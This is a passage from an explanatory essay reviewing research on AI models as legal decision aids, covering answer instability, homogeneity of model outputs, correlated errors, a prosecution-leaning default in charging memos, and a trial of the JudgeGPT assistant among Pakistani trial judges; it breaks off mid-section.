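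The facts of past cases influenced all six Claude and GPT models, including the largest. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, past cases that plainly deserved approval made the models 13 to 41 points less likely to approve the new request. For example, ten minutes of hot water seems a minor problem next to a rental with no running water. Some Chinese law students reacted the same way when they sentenced defendants after reading about harsher cases. So the cases a search engine supplies can change a model's decision even if the model ignores their outcomes.

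### Do the models give stable answers?

A model can favour settled law consistently only if its answers are consistent, and several researchers have found that they aren't. In 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a set of legal disputes. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, some models gave different answers to the same question in up to half of the disputes. Jonathan Choi's *Off-The-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* reports that the wording of a question strongly affects the answer and that models disagree with one another. Waldon and colleagues also found that slight changes in wording could change the answer. They add that the training text doesn't represent ordinary language, which matters when a judge asks a model what a word ordinarily means.

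In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein re-examined published examples of judges and scholars using models to interpret legal texts. In one, an appeals judge had asked chatbots whether "landscaping" covers installing a trampoline. Small changes to the model, its settings or the question often produced a different answer, sometimes one that would have changed who won.

GPT-4o's results in the war crimes case fit these findings. When Posner and Saran repeated all 100 runs with the same settings, 24 outcomes changed, yet GPT-4o cited precedent in nearly every explanation. Judges who used such a tool could end up citing more similar authorities without reaching more similar decisions.

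Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, seem much more consistent on clear questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer to every version of the car accident case in every run. GPT-5 did so again after Posner and Saran rewrote the instructions to tell it that it was in an experiment.

This doesn't settle how the models behave on hard questions. If a model picks the same side with probability *p* each time, two separate runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 4% when *p* is 0.98 and 48% when *p* is 0.6. A model can therefore be almost perfectly consistent on a question with a clear answer and nearly random on a contested one. The refund experiment suggests that even the newest models are still easily swayed on close calls, since their decisions shifted with the surrounding cases. Answers also varied on identical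 requests. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each of 310 requests four times without any past cases, 65 got mixed answers. When it decided each of those 65 another 34 times, it approved 24 of them between 25% and 75% of the time. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning step turned off, so these figures don't show how often the strongest reasoning models would give mixed answers.

### Is a judge who always follows the rules a good judge?

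Legal formalism is the view that judges should apply the law as written and leave their own sense of justice out of it. Legal realists hold that judges don't work that way in practice, and many think they shouldn't. A formalist would therefore count GPT-5's perfect score as a success, while a realist might consider it a defect.

Realists argue that no legislature or court can foresee every situation, so judges sometimes have to bend a rule to avoid a result nobody would defend. Posner and Saran say such departures help keep the public's confidence in the courts. They also argue that GPT-4o's formalism probably isn't a sign of superior judgment, because it decided like law students, and hardly anyone thinks law students judge better than judges.

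A formalist can reply that experience may teach bad habits as well as good ones. In the war crimes case, the experienced judges were moved by the defendant's remorse, which has little or nothing to do with whether he had aided the crimes. *Judge AI* also discusses a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted this so much better than the judges that using it could have cut jailing by 42% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because they considered the seriousness of the charge, which the law excluded. Realists answer that few areas of law have a single measurable goal.

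Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that even a formalist model makes value judgments, because deciding what a legal term covers always involves a choice about what the law should do. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that courts' decisions have authority because judges reason from the sources to a conclusion, and that a model can produce a persuasive opinion without anyone having done that reasoning. Both objections would apply even if the model's answers were perfectly stable.

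The models' formalism may also depend on the role they are given. Models told to act as judges decide like formalists, and Posner and Saran suggest that this comes from training text in which judges and textbooks describe judging as the neutral application of rules. But when Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked four models, including GPT-5, to forecast US Supreme Court decisions, the models predicted too many splits along ideological lines.

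The Kansas damages cap shows how the dispute bears on entrenchment. In the accident experiment, 19 of the 61 judges applied the cap, although the law as Klerman and Spamann read it required 28 to do so. The sample is too small to prove that judges were avoiding the cap. If they were, they anticipated the Kansas Supreme Court, which struck it down in 2019, a year or two later. Realists would say that the judges noticed an injustice before the law corrected it. Formalists would say that only the Kansas Supreme Court had the authority to make the change, and that the driver was entitled to the cap until it did. A court staffed by GPT-5 would have applied the cap in every case where the law required it, and would have stopped as soon as someone added the 2019 decision to the case file.

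## Do different AI models give the same answers, reasons and mistakes?

If rival AI models all lean the same way, a judge's choice of model makes little difference. The evidence on whether they reach the same outcomes is mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made by different companies, reached the same decision as each other in every version of the car accident case, but the answer to the "landscaping" question could change with the model. Researchers have studied models' reasons and mistakes more thoroughly, though mostly outside the law.

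### Essays on the same question

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and AI models on the same questions. It uses 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a former New York Times feature in which several invited writers answered the same question in short essays. Another 448 come from 61 forums in Boston Review, a magazine of politics and ideas, where the replies are longer. Five models from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays on these questions.

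Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument, the overall claim the essay defends. It then classified every pair of main arguments within a debate by whether they substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, and each agreed with the model on 93% of them.

The study's main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments that nobody else in the group made. A larger group offers more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a random sample of a fixed size:

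*U<sub>m</sub>* = the average, over all arguments in the group, of C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

*n* is the number of arguments in the group, *m* is the sample size, and *d* is the number of other arguments that overlap with a given argument. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that none of the overlapping arguments is in the same sample.

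In the first version of the marina example, four of the ten judges relied on the old shipping case, three on unfairness to consumers, and three on the owner not having seen the clause. In a sample of five, a judge who relied on the shipping case has a unique reason only if the other four judges are all among the six who gave other reasons, which happens in 15 of 126 possible samples (12%). For a judge in either smaller group, the figure is 35 of 126 (28%). The average over all ten judges is 21%. It would be zero if all ten gave the same reason and 100% if each gave a different one.

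The models scored far lower than the human writers:

| Unique rate | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures. Of the models' arguments, 77% overlapped with at least one human argument in the same New York Times debate. On questions with two clear sides, 63% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76% of the human essays.

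Two features of the comparison probably widen the gap. First, the researchers picked one representative main argument per model, so the 3.4% means that the models' typical answers nearly always coincide, but it leaves out the unusual answers a model occasionally gives. Second, editors invited the human writers, and presumably wanted a lively debate and chose people who would disagree. Courts don't assign cases that way, so ten judges with the same case would probably have a lower unique rate than ten New York Times contributors.

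The second objection applies less to the figures for supporting arguments, because they come from debates in which several people and all five models had reached the same main argument. The people still supported it in more varied ways than the models did. They tended to cite a particular event, such as Hurricane Sandy, or propose something specific, such as physically separated bicycle lanes. The models more often appealed to unnamed research or general principles.

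### Asking for variety

Kim, Chang and colleagues also asked each model for a whole set of essays that differed as much as possible. The share of a model's main arguments that were unique within its set rose substantially, to between 45% (GPT-5.5) and 82% (Gemini), and Gemini's set was more varied than the human one.

The new variety only partly matched the human kind. A typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments that people had made, and all five together produced 74%. Together they found 98% of the arguments that several people had made but only 68% of those that a single person had made. Many of the models' arguments had no human counterpart, which isn't a fault in itself, because nine writers can't think of every argument. On these figures, a judge who asked five models for every plausible reading of the marina clause would almost certainly get the popular ones but might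 miss an unusual one that a single colleague would have thought of.

In a third test, each model received one human writer's main argument, tone and a short anonymous biography, and wrote the essay from that person's point of view. This test is the closest of the three to legal work, where lawyers have already chosen a position. When a model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, it gave much the same reasons for each, with only 18% of its supporting arguments unique on average.

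This is one of the essay studies behind the Slaw columnist's prediction, but Kim, Chang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to legal reasoning. Their models had no search tools, case file or opposing briefs. The models may also have seen some of the older debates in training, so the researchers checked the six latest Boston Review forums, some of which appeared after training ended. Human writers still led there, 84% to 36%, so the models weren't simply repeating debates they had seen.

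### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied a wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and had each of 25 models answer every question 50 times. To measure how similar the answers were, they used software to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. A pair of answers scores close to 1 if their lists point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

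When a model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of model-question pairs. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the paper's best-known example, the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, their 1,250 answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

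In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford University challenged these findings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, starting with the two clusters. A two-dimensional map of embeddings discards most of the information in them. In the Stanford group's own version of the experiment, with 15 mostly newer models, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three methods of finding clusters in the full data all found more than two, and usually many more.

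Claude Fable 5 then recorded what each answer compared time to. Some answers made several comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other comparisons were rarer still. When the researchers applied the same method to the original authors' data from 43 models, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tested, so time was a favorable example for the original claim.

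This objection corrects the description, but it doesn't make the answers look much more varied. For precedent, one dominant answer is worse than two equally common ones. If the models recommended the same case as often as they offered the river, they would match the tool imagined earlier, which recommends the same case in 90% of its answers.

The Stanford group's second objection is to the comparison that made the similarity scores look high. Jiang and colleagues had compared pairs of answers to the same question with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder test, using pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70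 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

An effect remains after this test. In the original study, about 61% of the pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. But those pairs were repeated answers by the same model. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what answers with different ideas score anyway. The similarity scores are better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models agree. The river count, which doesn't depend on the scores, is stronger evidence that they do.

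Neither group compared the models' answers with people's. People have called time a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them. *Argument Collapse* does include human answers, and its models' answers were less varied than people's, although on a different kind of task.

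The third dispute is about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to make a model's word choices more varied, but the answers remained alike. In the version of their paper that the Stanford group quotes, they concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. In another version, they more cautiously describe training as one part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies, and that min-p had never been shown to increase variety.

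They then tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Each rewording scored higher than the plain request on 80% to 92% of their measures of variety. With the most effective rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and nobody checked whether the answers were still good. A software company could build such instructions into a legal assistant so that judges wouldn't have to add them themselves.

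### When two models are both wrong

Agreement between models is welcome when they are right, and two accurate models will agree on most questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The multiple-choice questions came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test results. Stanford's leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one on the AI platform Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 harder questions.

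When two models both got a question wrong on the Stanford leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

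The researchers used regression to find which features went with shared mistakes. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and 7 on the Hugging Face one. Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design, added about 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size were also more alike. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Courts will presumably buy accurate models, and with those, using a rival supplier's model adds the least independence.

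Shared mistakes make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Similarly, if a law clerk asks a second chatbot to check the first one's reading of a statute, the second may approve a mistake that both make.

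When models judge alike, the same people can also be rejected everywhere. The researchers simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unqualified, in which case 20 careful recruiters working separately would have rejected them too. So we can't tell from the 20% how much of the exclusion comes from a flaw the models share.

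### How much agreement should we expect?

The same difficulty affects the exam results. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that any claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Garg co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a second look at his own result.

If two models each answer 80% of a test correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. Now suppose that half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model gets 60% of the hard half right. Each still scores 80%. If their mistakes on the hard questions are independent, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of that half, or 8% of the whole test. That is twice the 4% baseline, although neither model has influenced the other and they share no flaw.

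Some wrong answers can also be more tempting than others. If 80% of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two, then two independent models that both miss it will agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. That is more than the 60% on the Stanford leaderboard and about twice the rate expected from random guessing.

When Jo and colleagues added a measure of question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement on both leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so mistakes that the models share can make a question look harder than it is. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training, the models seemed independent for this reason. The excess agreement among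 OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers can't tell whether the models on the Stanford leaderboard are independent or all so similar that the method can't detect it. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for research on how AI models work, but less for a court system. A litigant who loses in every region through the same mistake is no better off if the mistake was an easy one to make. Courts would need to know whether lawyers and judges make the same mistakes as the models. If they do, AI adds few new shared mistakes. If the models make different ones, AI adds those to the existing mistakes, and a second opinion from another model will often miss them. Neither leaderboard study compares the models' mistakes with those of lawyers.

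### A default towards prosecution

The memo study that the Slaw columnist cites tested ChatGPT on a real legal task. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had it write more than 140,000 memos about whether to prosecute someone the police had arrested. They expected to find racial bias, but found almost no difference between suspects with typically Black and typically white names. The memos did, however, strongly tend to favor charges.

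The model wrote the memos from 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offenses. The team made 30 versions of each report with different names, and a matching set with a legal flaw added, such as an illegal search or a sign that the police had the wrong person. The flaws ranged from minor to severe. The team gave the model each version with four sets of instructions, which varied in detail and in whether the user was a prosecutor or a defense lawyer. With each memo, the model gave a score on a 100-point scale, where anything above 50 favored charges.

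With detailed instructions, a defense lawyer as the user and no added flaw, the average score was about 74. The study's regression shows how it changed:

- Making the user a prosecutor added about 7 points.
- Short instructions added about 11.
- A minor flaw took off about 4 points, and a moderate one about 6.
- A severe flaw took off about 35, which brought the average below 50. With short instructions, a severe flaw had much less effect, and the average stayed at 60 or above.

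One memo written for a defense lawyer acknowledged that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but predicted that the prosecution would go ahead.

The finding that the model favored prosecution even when helping the defense is weaker than it sounds. Pulvino and colleagues designed the defense instructions to show what a defense lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so a high score can be a forecast of charges that a pessimistic defense lawyer might also make. The study also has no scores from human prosecutors, who might well charge most of these cases. The weak response to moderate flaws is better evidence of a problem, because it comes from comparing the model's answers on nearly identical reports.

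The study also tested only one model, the long-outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo. It shows that a model can have a default outcome that users wouldn't notice from any single memo, but not that rival models share the default. GPT-4o's tendency to uphold convictions in the war crimes experiment also suggests a default, but both models come from the same company. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a newer system in which a model reviews an initial judgment as a defense lawyer and argues for grounds such as self-defense. Adding a second role may be an easy way to bring in reasons that a single answer leaves out, much as an opposing lawyer does in court.

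### Why models resemble one another

One proposed cause is that developers train their models on much of the same public writing, so the models learn the same common arguments. Pulvino and colleagues suggest this explains the lean towards prosecution. Charging documents and police reports present the prosecution's side, more than 90% of convictions come from guilty pleas, and dismissed cases leave few documents behind. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine the training text. They also found that telling the model to help the defense made little difference, which fits their explanation but also many others.

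The results on essays and exams are also consistent with the models having learned from the same text. Most of the models' arguments were ones that people had made, and the models were best at finding those that several people had made. The errors shared by accurate models from different companies fit this explanation too, since those models have presumably learned the same material more thoroughly. But Jiang and colleagues note that companies keep their training data secret. They list shared data and text written by other AI models as possible causes, but say their study doesn't establish the cause.

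Models are less varied than the text they learn from, so shared text can't be the whole explanation. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model wrote varied less than the code in its training data. The gap was larger for models that had gone through preference tuning, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers usually do this with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's ratings and scores the main model's answers. The main model learns to produce answers that score well.

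The most direct evidence on preference tuning is a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues. It found that preference-tuned models gave less varied answers than models trained only on examples of good answers. *Argument Collapse* suggests one reason. It tested two reward models on pairs of human essays from the same debate, one making an argument that other writers had also made and one making a unique argument. The reward models preferred the essay with the common argument in 75% and 67% of the debates. When a person and a model had defended the same main argument, both reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate.

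Common arguments may be common because they are good. An evaluator that scored only argument quality also preferred them, in 62% of the debates. But Jiang and colleagues found that reward models tracked the average human rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good. In their study, 25 people rated each of several answers to the same question. A model trained on reward models' scores may learn to give one answer where people would have been happy with several.

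Preference tuning more easily explains why one model gives a narrow range of answers than why different companies' models give the same answers. To explain the similarity between models, the companies' raters or reward models would also have to prefer the same things. That seems likely, but none of these studies tested it by training models with and without the same ratings.

Shared components are a simpler cause that a court could check for itself. Models with the same base architecture made more similar mistakes on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Pulvino and colleagues note that many specialized legal products run on general models such as OpenAI's. Legal tools from three different vendors may therefore contain the same model, in which case their answers will differ only because of differences in their instructions and search software.

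## Do people, and judges, converge when they use AI?

Similar answers from AI models make court decisions more alike only if judges and lawyers adopt them. Researchers have studied adoption among forecasters, paid online writers and, in one large experiment, Pakistan's trial judges.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

On the website Metaculus, people estimate the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast, a median that gives recent estimates more weight. Many of its questions have been resolved as yes or no, so researchers can measure the forecasts' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses the site to test whether AI models make the same errors and whether people have adopted them.

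Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes on each of 568 yes-or-no questions that had closed between 2019 and 2025. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of any two models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some models' training data probably included some of the outcomes, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty. The average correlation stayed at about 0.78.

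Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one source, and notes that in earlier research the errors of human forecasters correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3. But the models' high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing independently pick a random probability between 0 and 1 for every question. If half the questions end in yes, the outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors, and each person's random choice adds 1/12 to their own. Their errors then correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. The three models did much better than random guessers, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them. Still, a correlation in this range can arise without any shared flaw, and Spiro didn't calculate the same figure for people answering the same questions.

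Spiro also estimates that asking all three models is equivalent to asking only about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) for *k* forecasters whose errors correlate at *ρ*, gives 1.2. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because averaging more forecasts cannot remove the randomness in an outcome. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Switching from one model to another would not have removed this bias.

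To find out whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The test compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community did tend to move towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But forecasters also learn more as an event approaches, which moves them towards the truth, and the models' answers often lie in the same direction. Spiro used a regression to separate the two:

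shift = *a* + *β*<sub>1</sub> × (outcome − earlier forecast) + *β*<sub>2</sub> × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The pull of the truth, *β*<sub>1</sub>, was 0.061 and clearly above zero. The pull of the models, *β*<sub>2</sub>, was 0.023, with a margin of error from −0.027 to 0.073. When the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community moved about 0.2 points towards it, which chance could easily explain. The spread of community forecasts didn't shrink either.

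This is weak evidence that people resist AI. With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second forecast also came only about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when none of the three models was available, so forecasters could at most have copied an older model. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to the models, since their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three.

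In a third study, Spiro compared the average errors of people and models in five subject areas. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the errors were strongly correlated (0.87). For example, both groups overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 points. On later questions the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what we'd expect if people were copying the models. Spiro suggests that the models had learned people's existing biases from their training text.

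If so, a legal assistant would mostly repeat mistakes that lawyers already make, and would make them harder to notice by seeming to confirm them. But a correlation across five subject areas is weak evidence. Only 60 of the questions, six of them about health, closed after ChatGPT's release, and Spiro's own test found that the change could be due to chance. People and models may also have looked alike in the earlier period because the same events surprised both.

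### Writers with and without an assistant

An AI assistant has more ways to influence judges than forecasters, because judges write while forecasters choose a number. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that people who took story ideas from an AI model wrote better stories, but that their stories were more similar to one another.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether the loss of variety depends on what writers are trying to achieve. They recruited 200 people online to write a short story of 250 to 350 words, and another 400 to write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In both experiments, they randomly assigned half the participants to write with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the other half to write alone. Participants with the chatbot had to use it at least once but could ignore its answers.

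The researchers also varied how participants could earn a bonus. Half of each group could earn one only by being among the most original writers, and had to imagine competing against thousands of other entries. The other half could earn one by meeting a standard of quality, as if trying to get an A in a writing class. This made four groups, each with 50 people in the story experiment and 100 in the pitch experiment.

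To measure variety, Jo and Raghavan scored how similar each text was to every other text in its group and took the average:

*Y<sub>i</sub>* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × the sum of *S*(*i*, *j*) over all other texts *j* in the group

*S* is the similarity of two texts and *n* is the number of texts in the group. Suppose a group has three texts, and the similarity is 0.9 between the first and second, 0.5 between the first and third, and 0.4 between the second and third. Each text's score is its average similarity to the other two, so the scores are 0.7, 0.65 and 0.45, and the group's average is 0.6. A lower average means a more varied group. The researchers repeated this with seven embedding models, which capture some mixture of meaning and style, and four measures of shared or repeated wording.

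The chatbot's first complete drafts were very alike, and many of its stories began with some version of "I woke up in". By the embedding measures, these drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people finally handed in, so editing restored much of the variety. But in 19 of 28 embedding tests, texts written with the chatbot were still significantly more alike than texts people had written alone. The 28 tests aren't independent, because each text went through all seven programs.

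By the end of the story experiment, editing had almost eliminated the difference in shared wording, but the difference in meaning and style remained. An analyst who looked only for repeated phrases in judgments could therefore miss convergence in how judges framed the issues.

In the pitch experiment, chatbot users offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied pitches than those offered a bonus for quality on six of the seven embedding measures. The story experiment, which had half as many people, found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't significant. Even with the originality bonus, chatbot users wrote less varied work than people working alone.

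To see how the variety came back, Jo and Raghavan measured how much chatbot text each person kept. They split the finished text into overlapping strings of words, ten words long for stories and three for pitches, and calculated the share that had appeared in a chatbot answer, excluding any string the user had typed into the chatbot first. Most people kept either a great deal or very little. In the pitch experiment, the typical user kept 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus.

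In the story experiment, people who kept less than the median amount of the chatbot's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone. They sent nearly three requests each and were more likely than people who kept more to ask for a complete draft, but they made few further requests and mostly wrote the story themselves. Some found the drafts too generic, and one, a novelist, objected to using AI in creative writing at all. So seeing the chatbot's version had little effect on people's stories unless they also used its text.

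The pattern was weaker for pitches. Among people with the quality bonus, even the lower adopters wrote pitches that were more alike than those of people working alone. Jo and Raghavan point out that median adoption was so high that someone below it could still have taken most of the pitch from the chatbot.

Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned the chatbot and the bonus, but each person decided how much text to keep. People who already had an unusual story in mind probably kept less and would have written something distinctive anyway. Persuading a judge to copy less might therefore restore less variety than the comparison suggests. The bonus gives firmer evidence because it was randomly assigned.

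Judges' incentives are closer to the quality bonus, because a trial judge who departs from accepted law risks reversal and no court pays a bonus for originality. Lawyers on the losing side gain by finding what an assistant left out, so their incentives are closer to the originality bonus. If the results carry over to courts, AI would make judges' drafts more alike than lawyers' briefs, and the briefs could restore some of the variety.

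People who kept more chatbot text reported more experience with AI, so judges may keep more as they get used to the tools. Even people who kept a lot of chatbot text often said they had stayed in control and put it into their own voice. Judges who say they do the thinking themselves, as senior English judges have, may well be right, but their impression alone isn't good evidence.

The originality bonus slightly lowered the writing's technical quality, as scored by another AI model, GPT-6 Luna. Among pitches with the same quality score, those written with the originality bonus were still more varied than those written with the quality bonus, so the drop in quality doesn't explain the extra variety.

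### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The only large experiment on judges using AI took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts had 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and test it on 1,559 trial judges in 118 district courts. The judges were all volunteers and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

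JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and draws on 128,292 court opinions from 1900 to 2024 and 943 statutes. It answers a request in four steps:

1. In advance, the software cuts every document into overlapping passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. When a judge types a request, the system turns it into search terms.
3. A ranking formula called BM25 scores the passages by how well their words match the search terms, and returns the best ten.
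4. The software adds those ten passages to the judge's request. The model writes an answer with footnotes, and the judge can open each one to read the source.

A hidden instruction tells the model to cite only cases that the search has supplied.

JudgeGPT's search method, BM25, doesn't directly favour frequently cited cases, as some legal search engines do. It also ignores a decision's age and the rank of the court, so an obscure ruling can come first if its words match the query. Two judges who describe the marina dispute differently, one as carelessness and the other as an unfair contract, would probably receive different passages. But every judge searches the same collection, so a decision missing from it can't appear in anyone's results. About 85% of the collection's documents come from one commercial database, easylaw.ai.

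The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The groups are uneven because demand was high and the academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the course. The targeted training was six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments in which judges practised research, summarizing and drafting, and learned to check the tool's citations against the sources.

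Training affected how much judges used JudgeGPT far more than access did. Forty weeks after receiving it, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 requests, while those with general training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. A court system can therefore license a tool for every judge without changing much, at least at first.

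In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used AI systems at work at least once or twice a week, and the figure was about 13 points higher among judges with targeted training. The trial thus compares judges who had a customized tool with judges who often used general ones, so it probably understates the effects of AI.

### What judges asked for, and how many cases they closed

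Judges used JudgeGPT mostly for legal research, improving text and generating text. In nearly 60% of requests, they asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much input. Requests in this last group are the most likely to bring a model's default views into judgments.

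Targeted training shifted requests towards improving and summarizing text and away from open-ended legal questions, where the model is most likely to invent an answer. This could also make judges less likely to converge on the same authorities, because a judge who asks for help with a finished paragraph has already chosen which cases to cite.

Mehmood and colleagues then asked whether courts resolved more cases. Official records count cases by district, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had received targeted training in March 2024. Districts with a larger share closed more cases that year, relative to earlier years. A typical district, with about 20% of its judges trained in that first wave, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of 29,200.

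The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The estimate implies that training every judge in a district would increase the number of cases decided by almost a third. Judges in the study decided about 115 cases a month, or 26 a week, so each would have to decide roughly eight more a week. Trained judges sent only about five requests a week, which seems too few to save that much time unless the course also improved other habits or led judges to use other AI tools.

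The share of trained judges in a district also depended on how many had volunteered, which the researchers didn't randomize. Districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found that districts with high and low shares looked similar beforehand.

### What the trial shows about quality, and what it leaves out

To check whether decisions got worse as courts resolved more cases, the researchers first looked at appeals within the district courts, which are heard by judges other than the original one. There were about 19 appeals on average for every 1,000 resolved cases, and that rate fell by less than 1% in a typical district. The fall was too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, but the rate didn't rise. The researchers can't yet measure how often higher courts reverse the decisions, because those appeals may take several years.

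They also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges wrote before and after the training and submitted as part of the course. The table shows the average for judges without JudgeGPT and the estimated change for judges who used it after targeted training.

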